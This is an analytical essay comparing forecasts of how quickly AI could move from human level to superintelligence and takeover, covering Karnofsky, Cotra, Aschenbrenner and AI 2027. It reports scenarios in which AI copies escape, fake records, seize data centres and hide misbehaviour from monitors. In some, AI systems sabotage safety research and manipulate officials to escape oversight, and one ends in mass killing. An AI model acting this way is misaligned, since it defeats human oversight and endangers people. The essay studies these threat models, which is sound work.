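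Cotra assumes a fast pace of research after deployment, and lists rapid takeoff among the simplifications that make the scenario easier to describe. Before deployment, science and the economy advance at about their 2022 pace. Afterwards the supply of top research talent grows by orders of magnitude, enough "to pack decades of innovation into months". Twenty years of progress in twelve months would be a 20-fold speedup, and thirty years in six months would be 60-fold. These figures cover science and technology in general, so they are not research multipliers. She explains the speedup by a loop in which the copies' research produces more and better copies, but doesn't calculate how fast the loop would run.

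Cotra's only estimate in years is for reaching the technology for a galaxy-scale civilisation, not for takeover. In a footnote she writes that, without deliberate efforts to slow things down, getting there from millions of deployed copies would probably take 2 to 5 years rather than 10 or more. Alex would need far less than that technology to win, so a takeover would presumably come earlier. The story therefore implies a gap of less than about five years between deployment and takeover, and possibly of only months. She describes Alex's abilities as growing in a very small amount of time from a human point of view. She also warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI systems are willing and able to take power, an attempt may be months away or already over. This is an estimate of how much warning people would get, and the gap between deployment and takeover could be much longer than that.

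Even an exact date for the coup wouldn't show how long after human-level AI it came, because Alex reaches human level in the laboratory and the story doesn't say how long Magma tests it before deployment. Cotra expected slower progress than the story describes, with many specialised models learning from years of use in the world and no sharp line between training and deployment. That would make it hard to say when human-level AI had arrived, and therefore how long it took to gain control. She thought the story's route was more likely the sooner AI able to transform science arrived, and in 2022 she put the chance of such AI arriving within ten years, by any route, at more than 5%.

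### Why the interval depends on deployment

| | Karnofsky | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Research speedup | Helps, but ordinary human skill in huge numbers may be enough | Essential; the story assumes decades of progress in months |
| Physical build-up | A safe site, then weapons, robots or control of existing equipment | New technology and the means to defend a data centre |
| Human response | People spread AI for profit, or restrict it and leave spare computers poorly protected | Magma races ahead and retrains Alex if it misbehaves |
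| Duration | None stated | None stated; less than about five years from deployment implied |

Karnofsky's copies don't have to build an army if businesses and governments have already connected them to robots, drones and weapons. But businesses need time to install such equipment, so the interval between human-level AI and takeover would include much of the time AI takes to spread through the economy. If that spread took ten years, a takeover that relied on it could happen about ten years after human-level AI, even if the final attack succeeded quickly.

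If people restrict AI to a few machines, the escaped copies have to grow from a much smaller base, because a copy can't bring its hardware with it. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing power each copy uses, 300 million copies working at once would need as much as about 200 million A100s provide. Chips ten times faster would reduce this to 20 million, which is still far too many to hide. A secret site with 10,000 A100s could run about 15,000 copies, which would need about 18 doublings to match the size of the world's workforce, compared with four from 300 million. If the number of copies doubled every six months, that would take nine years rather than two. The copies might not need to match the human workforce to win, and Karnofsky expects the spare computing power in a cautious world to make growth easier. But his claim that caution could be more dangerous doesn't imply that takeover would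 be faster.

Alex depends on deployment more directly, since Magma decides how many copies of Alex there are and when they get access to the world. If Magma kept them in the laboratory for two years, takeover would come at least two years after human-level AI, unless Alex escaped. Cotra sets aside escape during training to keep the story simple, though she considers it plausible. Magma could also deploy a few thousand copies on separate tasks and let its researchers check each result before the copies used it. That would slow the growth in Alex's abilities and give the researchers a better chance of keeping up. Cotra doesn't explore this because she assumes Magma pushes ahead as fast as it can.

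### Whether people could switch the copies off

The copies run on machines that people own, power and repair. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but expects a large population of AIs to find a way round it, such as a hidden headquarters or faked records. With this many chips, faked records are more promising than a hidden headquarters, since the copies could stay in the data centres that already run them. But, like Sable, they would then have to wait for robots or human allies to take over the electricity supply and repairs before they could openly turn against everyone.

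In the LessWrong discussion of *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, one commenter argued that Alex could secure its rewards much more easily by seizing a data centre or the company than by defeating humanity. Cotra's essay includes such a seizure, but Alex then has to defend the building against people who want it back. In another reply, she described AIs trying to escape human control as "functionally at war with humanity", because people could destroy their data centres. Seizing the building might take days, but the war could last much longer. She doubted that the AIs would need to kill everyone, and expected violence perhaps on the scale of past conquests by technologically stronger peoples.

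Magma could also shut Alex down at the first sign of trouble. Cotra thinks Magma would give up a great deal by doing so, because a competitor would probably deploy a similar and perhaps less safe system. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky attributed the race less to this kind of pressure and argued that too many of those involved want to race. If he is right, a company might not switch off a valuable system even if its competitors promised to stop too.

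Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the danger to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks, then quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. The comparison leaves out a human advantage. Revolutions divide a population into competing sides, but nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so nearly everyone who recognised one would have a reason to help stop it.

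The copies also have the same weaknesses. If researchers catch one copy plotting, they can study it, change the training and update every copy almost at once. Cotra replies that punishment would teach Alex to avoid only the misbehaviour that people might detect. Alex would become more patient, which could lengthen the time before a takeover attempt but make the attempt harder to foresee. Staged opportunities to seize power would have the same limitation, because Alex could wait for a sign that researchers didn't have the resources to fake, such as news that someone had factored an extremely large number. Cotra credits this example to Paul Christiano.

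One of the stronger safeguards Cotra suggests is to have different models watch one another. Some would predict what security cameras in data centres will show, while others would earn rewards for exposing plots. Karnofsky doubts that rival AIs would protect people, because a balance of power among them wouldn't help if they had more in common with one another than with humans. This argument depends on his starting assumption that AI systems would cooperate, even when rival companies or governments run them.

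## Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness": about a year to superintelligence, then military dominance

Karnofsky and Cotra did not say when human-level copies might take over. Two years later, in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner put dates on what a similar workforce would do, and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He had spent a year at OpenAI researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), so he had a financial stake in the forecast.

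Aschenbrenner's timeline starts early because he defines AGI as models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This doesn't require robots or the ability to do all remote work.

| Step | His interval or date | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do an AI researcher's job | "by 2027" | Estimate from trend lines |
| Superintelligence | "perhaps in less than one year" after that | Estimate that assumes research runs ten times faster |
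| Superintelligence, if automation is slower | "by the end of the decade" | Estimate with an allowance for delays |
| Robots that can do physical work | "a few years of delay" | Rough upper limit |
| Existing US weapons become obsolete | "By the early 2030s" | Estimate, qualified by "probably" |
| Lead that lets one state dominate another | "a year or two or three" | Illustration based on the 1991 Gulf War |

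Aschenbrenner's timeline runs from AGI in 2027 to an obsolete US arsenal in the early 2030s, which implies a total of three to six years, though he never states one.

Aschenbrenner arrives at his 2027 date for AGI by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly threefold, and that better algorithms add about as much again. He also adds gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work on their own. Together these should produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Published data support the growth rates, but no comparable evidence supports the claim that one more jump produces an AI researcher.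 He admits that comparing AI with people at different ages is flawed.

### A decade of research in a year

The next step is the one that makes the interval short. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* contains the calculation:

1. By 2027, AI companies have tens of millions of chips' worth of computing power, measured in A100s, each costing about a dollar an hour to run.
2. At the 2024 price of the model GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model produces. Thirty million chips would therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
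3. A person thinks at something like 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour matches about 170 million people. He rounds this to 200 million.
4. Half the chips are set aside for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night.
5. Algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so ten years of human research would make them about 100,000 times more efficient.
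6. The automated researchers work ten times as fast as the few hundred people at a leading company, so the ten years take one.

Karnofsky estimated 300 million copies from the computing power needed for training, and Aschenbrenner estimated 100 million from the price of running a model. The estimates are close, but both depend on a guess about how much computation equals a human thought. If a good researcher's thinking took 1,000 tokens a minute, Aschenbrenner's estimate would fall to 10 million automated researchers.

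That wouldn't change the final answer, which barely depends on the number of researchers. The tenfold speedup in step 6 is a research multiplier that Aschenbrenner assumes, and he calls it conservative because the workforce has grown about a million-fold. That implies each tenfold increase in researchers speeds up progress by only about 47%. If the extra researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish and the multiplier were 3, the same decade of progress would take more than three years, while a multiplier of 30 would shorten it to four months.

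As in Cotra's estimate for A100s, a company could also run fewer copies faster. Aschenbrenner cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that 125 copies working in parallel could be exchanged for one copy working 25 times as fast, which would reduce the total work done by four-fifths.

Aschenbrenner says a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency would equal the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from a system that already matches expert researchers. By his own estimates, however, better algorithms supplied only one to two orders of magnitude of the earlier jump, and most of the rest came from larger computers. A jump of that size from algorithms alone would be unprecedented, though he points out that many of the field's breakthroughs were simple, which suggests that plenty of others remain.

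### The bottlenecks and his allowance for each

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect superintelligence overnight. He goes through the main reasons a million times more research effort would not produce a million times more progress, and lowers his estimate of progress for each one.

| Obstacle | Aschenbrenner's allowance |
|---|---|
| Too little computing power for experiments | Reduces a million-fold rise in effort to a tenfold rise in speed |
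| Parts of the research job that resist automation | Adds "a couple years" |
| Ideas that get harder to find | None over the first 100,000-fold gain, though progress must slow eventually |
| Physical limits on how efficient algorithms can be | None over the same range |

Aschenbrenner considers computing power the most important limit on automated research, because automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than the people they replaced. He answers that researchers usually test ideas on a small scale first. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on eight chips in a few days, and he says that by 2027 a company could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's quality in a year. He adds that automated researchers could choose experiments more carefully. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and skipping uninformative experiments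 would cut the computing power needed by a factor of three to ten on most projects. These informal opinions are about the closest thing to evidence for the tenfold multiplier.

The best objection Aschenbrenner has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress on leading models. If extra researchers helped so much, the academics should have contributed more. Bradbury thinks they haven't because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that few of the academics are strong enough to count, that until recently most of them didn't study language models, and that they don't know the companies' methods. All of this may be true, but it only shows that the academics are a poor test, not how much a company's own researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.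 Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* later similarly concluded that computing power probably wouldn't slow the process until its late stages.

Training the final model also takes months. Aschenbrenner proposes doing only one or two large runs during the year, or giving up one of the five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to cut a three-month run to nine days. Fewer runs would mean larger jumps between models, which he finds frightening because people would have less chance to study the steps in between.

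Aschenbrenner's slower timetable allows for tasks that resist automation. In 2026 or 2027, AI does most of an engineer's work, with some blind spots, and speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times. In 2027 or 2028, it automates more than 90% of research and speeds it up at least threefold. The tenfold speedup and superintelligence follow in 2028 or 2029. The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is therefore roughly one or two years, depending on which earlier stage counts as human-level.

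Aschenbrenner argues against diminishing returns with rough arithmetic. Over four years, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. Once AI does the research, algorithms that are 100 times more efficient let a company run 100 times as many researchers on the same chips. If the next 100-fold gain needs only ten times as many, progress speeds up. But by his own trend rate, the companies' computing power also grew about 100-fold over those four years, and some of the progress must have come from that. He replies that more efficient algorithms also stretch the chips available for experiments, but the growth in computing power still weakens the inference from headcount alone. His fallback argument is that a million-fold increase in effort would produce a large one-time gain even if the feedback died out.

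### One state over another

In a footnote to *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner says he worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unforeseen dangers than about misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. He adds that authoritarian governments might use superintelligence to dominate for billions of years. *The Free World Must Prevail* applies these worries to a race between the United States and China, in which whichever country gets superintelligence first can defeat the other.

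Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. The US-led coalition destroyed most of the Iraqi army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He attributes this to weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq, which fits his figure of "a year or two or three". But the coalition had already built its weapons, and its troops knew how to use them. A state with a two-year lead in designs would still have to manufacture the weapons, and Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories for that. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. He argues that tiny drones and better sensors could find and destroy an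 enemy's nuclear forces, but doesn't say how long the drones and sensors would take to develop and build.

He also says that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the transition to superintelligence is fast. Six months at ten times the normal pace is only five years of weapons development, so the claim rests instead on the possibility that the first superintelligences could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, before any industrial expansion. Like Yudkowsky's self-copying machines, these weapons could be used without waiting for factories to be built, and the case for them is just as speculative.

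If China's government defeated the United States with AI that obeyed every order, Americans would lose control over their future to other humans. This would not be an AI takeover, although most of the world's people might be just as powerless as after one. In this case, the interval between human-level AI and disempowerment would end when one state's lead became too large for any other to close. Aschenbrenner gives no date for that point. On his fastest assumptions it could come within one to two years of AGI, and if victory needs an industrial build-up, it would come in the early 2030s.

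The second route is loss of control to the AI itself. Situational Awareness describes AI going in less than a year from systems that people can correct by rating their answers to systems whose work people can't understand. Aschenbrenner expects armed forces to depend on such systems within "a small number of years", because any country that refused to use them would be at the mercy of its rivals. If the systems were not reliably obedient, they might conspire to remove humans from power, "whether suddenly or gradually". He gives no date for this either. The point of no return might come about a year after AGI, when a superintelligence copies itself out of its developer's computers, or a few years later, when it runs the military.

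The race between states makes loss of control more likely because it limits the time people can spend on safety. Aschenbrenner suggests that developers may need to pause for six months during the transition. That would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would be too short for it. He dismisses an international treaty as "fanciful", since either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it, and hopes instead that the United States gets far enough ahead to offer China a deal. On this view, the interval is short because countries are racing for a lead, and it could be lengthened mainly by one country getting well ahead.

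### His dates in late 2026

As of October 2026, the early part of Aschenbrenner's timetable looks roughly right. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark 2026) that engineers and researchers were handing larger and more complex parts of their work to AI systems. This resembles the nearly automated engineer that Aschenbrenner expected in 2026 or 2027. Clark also reprinted a statement, signed by staff at the main Western AI companies, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". These are the companies' own judgments, and they are evidence about when AGI might arrive. They don't test the assumption that automated research would run ten times faster, so the year between AGI and superintelligence is still a conjecture.

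His political forecasts have done less well. He expected officials in Washington to be seriously discussing a new Manhattan Project by 2026 or 2027. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, the government is running such a project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merged into it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 blog post, Dubach found the forecasts more convincing on computing power and energy than on political coalitions. Dubach wrote that commercial deals and looser export controls had gone against the tighter security Aschenbrenner predicted, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI had weakened his case for optimism about control.

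The statement's signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and chief scientists from several companies, also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Aschenbrenner had assumed that nobody would slow down without a secure lead. The request is far from an agreement to slow down, but such an agreement could lengthen the year he expected between human-level AI and superintelligence, without either country needing a secure lead first.

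## AI 2027: nine months to the point of no return, three years to extinction

Aschenbrenner expected about a year between AGI and superintelligence but put no date on the loss of control. AI 2027, published in April 2025, gave dates for superintelligence and the loss of control. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the events, and Scott Alexander turned them into a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the race ending, nearly everyone is dead by the middle of 2030. The team wrote the race ending first, following what they thought most plausible.

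### The race ending month by month

OpenBrain calls its AI systems Agent-1 to Agent-5, and each one helps to build the next.

| Date | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 can do all coding; the research multiplier is 4 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 to itself |
| June 2027 | The multiplier reaches 10 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best human AI researchers; the multiplier reaches 25 | The White House plans for a rogue AI but thinks one unlikely |
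| September 2027 | Agent-4 brings the multiplier to 50 | Safety staff find signs that it is working against them |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 works on its successor | An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 far exceeds the best human AI researchers | OpenBrain gives it more autonomy |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is superintelligent | Senior officials start to rely on its advice |
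| End of 2028 | Its factories make a million robots a month | Workers who have lost their jobs build the factories |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1 | Both governments believe they have made peace |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 releases biological weapons | Most people die within hours |

Algorithmic progress speeds up much less than the workforce grows. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and Agent-3 is not yet good at choosing which experiments to run. By June the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Overall AI progress is still only about five times as fast as before, because roughly half of it used to come from more computing power, which keeps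 growing at its normal rate.

In September, OpenBrain's monitoring systems find that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when random noise disturbs their thinking, which suggests that the undisturbed copies may have been sabotaging it. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3. Executives answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government puts its own people on an oversight committee, which decides by a two-vote margin to keep using Agent-4.

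Agent-4 then takes about two months to work out how to build a smarter AI that shares its aims. The same problem holds up Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable for three years. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at sixty times human speed, which comes to about 3 million researcher-years over two months. It also makes the problem easier by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. It does most of the work in plain sight, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very like research on making it loyal to OpenBrain.

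This step affects the length of the interval, and the authors can offer little evidence for it. They admit in their notes to AI 2027 that an AI might find its successors harder to control than the story supposes. It would then have more reason to escape from its data centre, which they consider possible but less likely. If it escaped, the story would be more like Gwern's or Karnofsky's, with copies hiding outside the company and a different timetable.

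### Nine months or more than three years

AI 2027 implies nine months to the point of no return and three and a quarter years to extinction, counted from March 2027. It gives the dates but states neither interval. The intervals are five months and three years if counted from July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. They are four months and a little under three years if counted from August, when AI can do all AI research.

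The end of the nine-month interval is based on one sentence. After describing the optimism of the 2027 holidays, AI 2027 says this was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. Nothing dramatic happens that month. By then Agent-5 advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. It knows what evidence would alarm the oversight committee and makes sure none appears.

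Humans could probably still "pull the plug" on Agent-5 in December if they tried, which is partly why it decides against a coup. The point of no return comes because the people who could shut it down no longer want to, and Agent-5 can keep it that way. "AI 2027" argues that the plot would work without superhuman persuasion, even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it offers officials useful advice and a reason to trust it that many of them already believed.

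This point of no return is hard to date. A defecting official or a new leak in February 2028 might still have changed the committee's mind, and AI 2027 allows for that with the word "probably". If people lose control because of the AI's political skill, the nine months depend on officials' willingness to trust it as well as on the speed of research. With a more suspicious government, the same research timetable could leave people in control well into 2028.

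The authors also warn against treating the dates as predictions to the month. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. They thought the progress that the story packs into 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The nine months could then be anywhere from under two months to almost four years.

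### Why the AI waits

For two and a half years of the longer interval, Agent-5 and its successor could win but choose not to fight. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, so in the scenario an overt takeover could have followed human-level AI within the year. It waits because it cares more about success than speed. By settling space a few years later, it loses a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, but it might lose everything in a failed coup because people still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons.

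Agent-5 runs on its developer's computers with the developer's approval, and it becomes more secure the longer it waits. A single deletion could have ended Gwern's AI, which did not wait.

Agent-5 uses the time to acquire the physical power it lacks. It persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the matching argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where factories can ignore ordinary regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and Agent-5 directs human construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories make equipment for further factories. In this part of the scenario, people shorten the interval by hurrying to build what the AI needs. Where regulators keep their usual procedures, as with new medicines, AI 2027 describes progress as faster than ever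 but still painfully slow.

The robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can buy from the human economy. The events in the story seem to require the faster rate. If output doubled once a year, factories making a million robots a month at the end of 2028 would have made about 32 million by mid-2030, compared with roughly 5 billion people of working age. But by then the story's factories have filled the special zones and large parts of the ocean, and are spreading over prairies and icecaps.

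Agent-5 also has a rival in DeepCent's AI, which has different goals, and a war between the two would put both at risk. They settle on Consensus-1, which both governments accept as a neutral enforcer of their peace treaty but which actually serves the two AIs. Consensus-1 has no competitor left, and everyone knows it could overpower humanity, but it waits because every month of consolidation improves its odds. It acts only when its factories need the land that people live on.

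The date of extinction is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI would need. A less patient Agent-5 might have attacked as soon as it had enough robots to run its own power stations, perhaps in 2029. One that found people useful or harmless might never have killed them, but the point of no return would still have been December 2027.

### The calculation behind the nine months

Kokotajlo and Lifland supported the story's dates with a separate forecast of takeoff. The AI 2027 forecast takes the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027 as given and assumes that the computing power used for training doesn't grow. It then divides the road to superintelligence into three gaps between four milestones:

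- **Superhuman coder:** does the coding work of the company's best engineer thirty times faster, with thirty times as many copies as the company has researchers.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** exceeds the best researcher by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the company's median researcher.
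- **Superintelligence:** exceeds the best professional by twice the margin between the best and the median, in every kind of cognitive work.

For each gap they estimate the human-only time, on a fixed supply of chips, and the multiplier at either end.

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier, start to end | Calculated time | Median of their simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
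| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | 0.3 years (3.6 months) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | 0.16 years (1.9 months) |

At a constant multiplier of 5 the first gap would last 9.6 months, but the multiplier rises along the way. Suppose that it grows by the same factor with each equal share of the work. If H is the human-only time, m₁ the multiplier at the start of the gap and m₂ the multiplier at the end, then

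**time = (H ÷ m₁) × (1 − m₁ ÷ m₂) ÷ ln(m₂ ÷ m₁)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first bracket is the time the gap would take if the multiplier never rose, and the rest is the reduction due to its rise. For the first gap, 0.8 years × 0.8 ÷ 1.61 gives 0.4 years, or 4.8 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that they raise the multiplier "exponentially", which could also mean steady exponential growth over calendar time. The three gaps would then take 3.9, 2.3 and 1.4 months. Their published medians for the second and third gaps match the formula above, not these shorter times, so the multiplier in their simulation evidently grows with work done.

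The formula gives 4.8 months for the first gap, while the simulation gives 3.6. They differ mostly because the table's four-year figure leaves out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the gap zero. Including that chance lowers the calculated median to about 4 months, which rounds to the published 0.3 years. The same method gives 0.96 years for the slowest tenth of cases, compared with the published 0.95.

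The simulated medians for the individual gaps add up to nine months, the length of the story's takeoff. The forecast's median for the whole takeoff is about a year, with superintelligence in April 2028. It is longer than the sum because each gap has a small chance of being extremely long, and one very slow gap is enough to make the whole takeoff slow. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, to some time after 2100.

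### Where the inputs come from

Most of that range comes from the last gap, where the 80% range of human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Even with the multiplier rising from 250 to 2,000, a million years of research would take more than 1,600 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper figure is probably too high, but note that improvements in software alone might slow dramatically before they reach superintelligence.

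The 19 years for the middle gap look precise but follow from a short chain of assumptions:

1. By the time AI matches the company's median researcher, the field has put in about ten years of research, measured at the 2025 level of effort.
2. Humans alone would need five more years to match the best researcher, so total effort grows from 10 years to 15, or by half.
3. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far from the best researcher as the best is from the median, so effort has to grow by half twice more: 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75.
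4. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves about 19.

If step 2 took ten years instead of five, effort would have to double twice more, from 20 to 80, and the gap would be 60 years. With the same multipliers, it would last about 11 months instead of 3.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland work through this case and treat it as possible.

Their assumptions also imply that each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of the AI's own labour about four times. In 2022 Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model they started from, estimated two doublings, and he later lowered his estimate to 1.2. He mainly measures how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match older systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this misses abilities the older algorithms couldn't have reached with any amount of computing power. They may be right, but such gains are much harder to measure, so their higher figure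 rests more on intuition.

The multipliers come from guesses and small surveys. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much a company would gain by concentrating its chips on one team at a time, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. The product of their guesses was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

They estimated the speedup from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. Multiplying the separate speedups gave 417 times, which they rejected because it felt too high. The other two methods relied on surveys and gave 26 and 24. In one survey, eight people who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind said how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, instead of the median. The middle answer was 6.25 times. In another, five current or former employees of leading companies imagined having thirty copies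 of every colleague, each working thirty times as fast. Their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from 1.5 to 20 times.

Squaring a survey answer about researchers' skill at choosing experiments then gives roughly another factor of ten, which brings the multiplier to 250. Choosing better experiments is also their main reply to the objection that the steps AI can't speed up will hold back the rest.

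The result depends heavily on these opinions. If every multiplier were a fifth as large, the three calculated times would total more than four years instead of ten months. If the rejected figure of 417 were right and the multiplier still rose tenfold, the middle gap would last about a week.

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted, were more cautious. Their median was 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second, although they thought humans alone would need only 11.5 years to close the second. They evidently expected AI to speed up the research by much less than 25 to 250 times.

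### A later start and a slower takeoff

Since April 2025 the same group has revised its forecasts of when AI will be able to do all coding and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. News reports of a "delay" to AI 2027 can refer to either forecast, but only the second changes the length of the interval.

| Work | AI can do all coding | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
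| Story, April 2025 | March 2027 | 9 months |
| Takeoff forecast, April 2025 | March 2027, by assumption | Median of about a year |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, with Lifland's settings | December 2031 | 26% chance of under a year, 43% of under three |
| Lifland's own judgment, December 2025 | Later than the model | 30% chance of under a year, 60% of under three |
| Update, August 2026 | Mid-2027 or early 2028, if progress keeps to 75% or 60% of the story's pace | Somewhat slower in the model than before |

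The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project put the arrival date about five years later than the comparable version of the old model, which gave January 2027 with Lifland's settings. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it also contained a bug. Another year came from changed estimates, mostly of how quickly AI learns to handle longer tasks, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from including the chips that experiments need. Most of the shift therefore came from corrections to the model, and little from disappointing AI progress. Lifland's median was already 2030 when the story appeared.

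Takeoff length changed for a separate reason. In the old forecast, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings would take about 3.2 times as long as the first. The new model compares how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments with how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In its median case, AI's improvement at this alone is not enough to keep research accelerating. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first.

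This comparison exaggerates the difference between the forecasts, because the new model also includes growth in computing power and the gains from automated coding, both of which speed up takeoff. The new model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Lifland shortened the model's takeoff further, because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes chips or automates the wider economy. He gives a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years. The story's nine-month takeoff doesn't convey the remaining 40% chance of a longer takeoff or none at all.

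Kokotajlo broadly agreed and also moved some probability towards faster takeoffs. He trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of arrival dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff in the next year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than the values of particular inputs.

In the model, the interval tends to be shorter when human-level AI arrives earlier. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have research accelerating at least as steeply as in the old forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because if human-level AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast. News that AI is ahead of schedule should therefore shorten one's estimate of the interval if the model is right, but might lengthen it if Kokotajlo's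 alternative is.

Other forecasts cover only when human-level AI will arrive. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research. Its model doesn't separate skill at coding from skill at choosing experiments, so it can't show what happens once AI is superhuman at choosing experiments. METR says takeoff could be faster than the model implies if such skill made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

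### The 2026 update

By August 2026 the expected arrival had moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project compared events with the story and found AI advancing at roughly 70 to 90% of the story's pace. At 75%, AI could do all of a company's coding by mid-2027, and at 60%, by early 2028. This milestone is slightly weaker than the superhuman coder the story places in March 2027.

Kokotajlo checked the result against a second method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. He put the current uplift at 2, meaning that AI adds as much output as each engineer produces alone. He expected this added output to double every five months, and took an uplift of 20 to mean that AI could do all the coding. The added output then has to grow from 1 to 19 times the engineer's own, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that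 gives May 2028.

The starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, while a METR study measured a speedup as low as 1.04, which METR thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04, with everything else unchanged, moves the date to the spring of 2030. Extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks AI can complete gave dates close to Kokotajlo's main estimate. He took the agreement as some reason for confidence, though he had guessed the inputs to all the methods. In December his settings had implied a date of about 2029.

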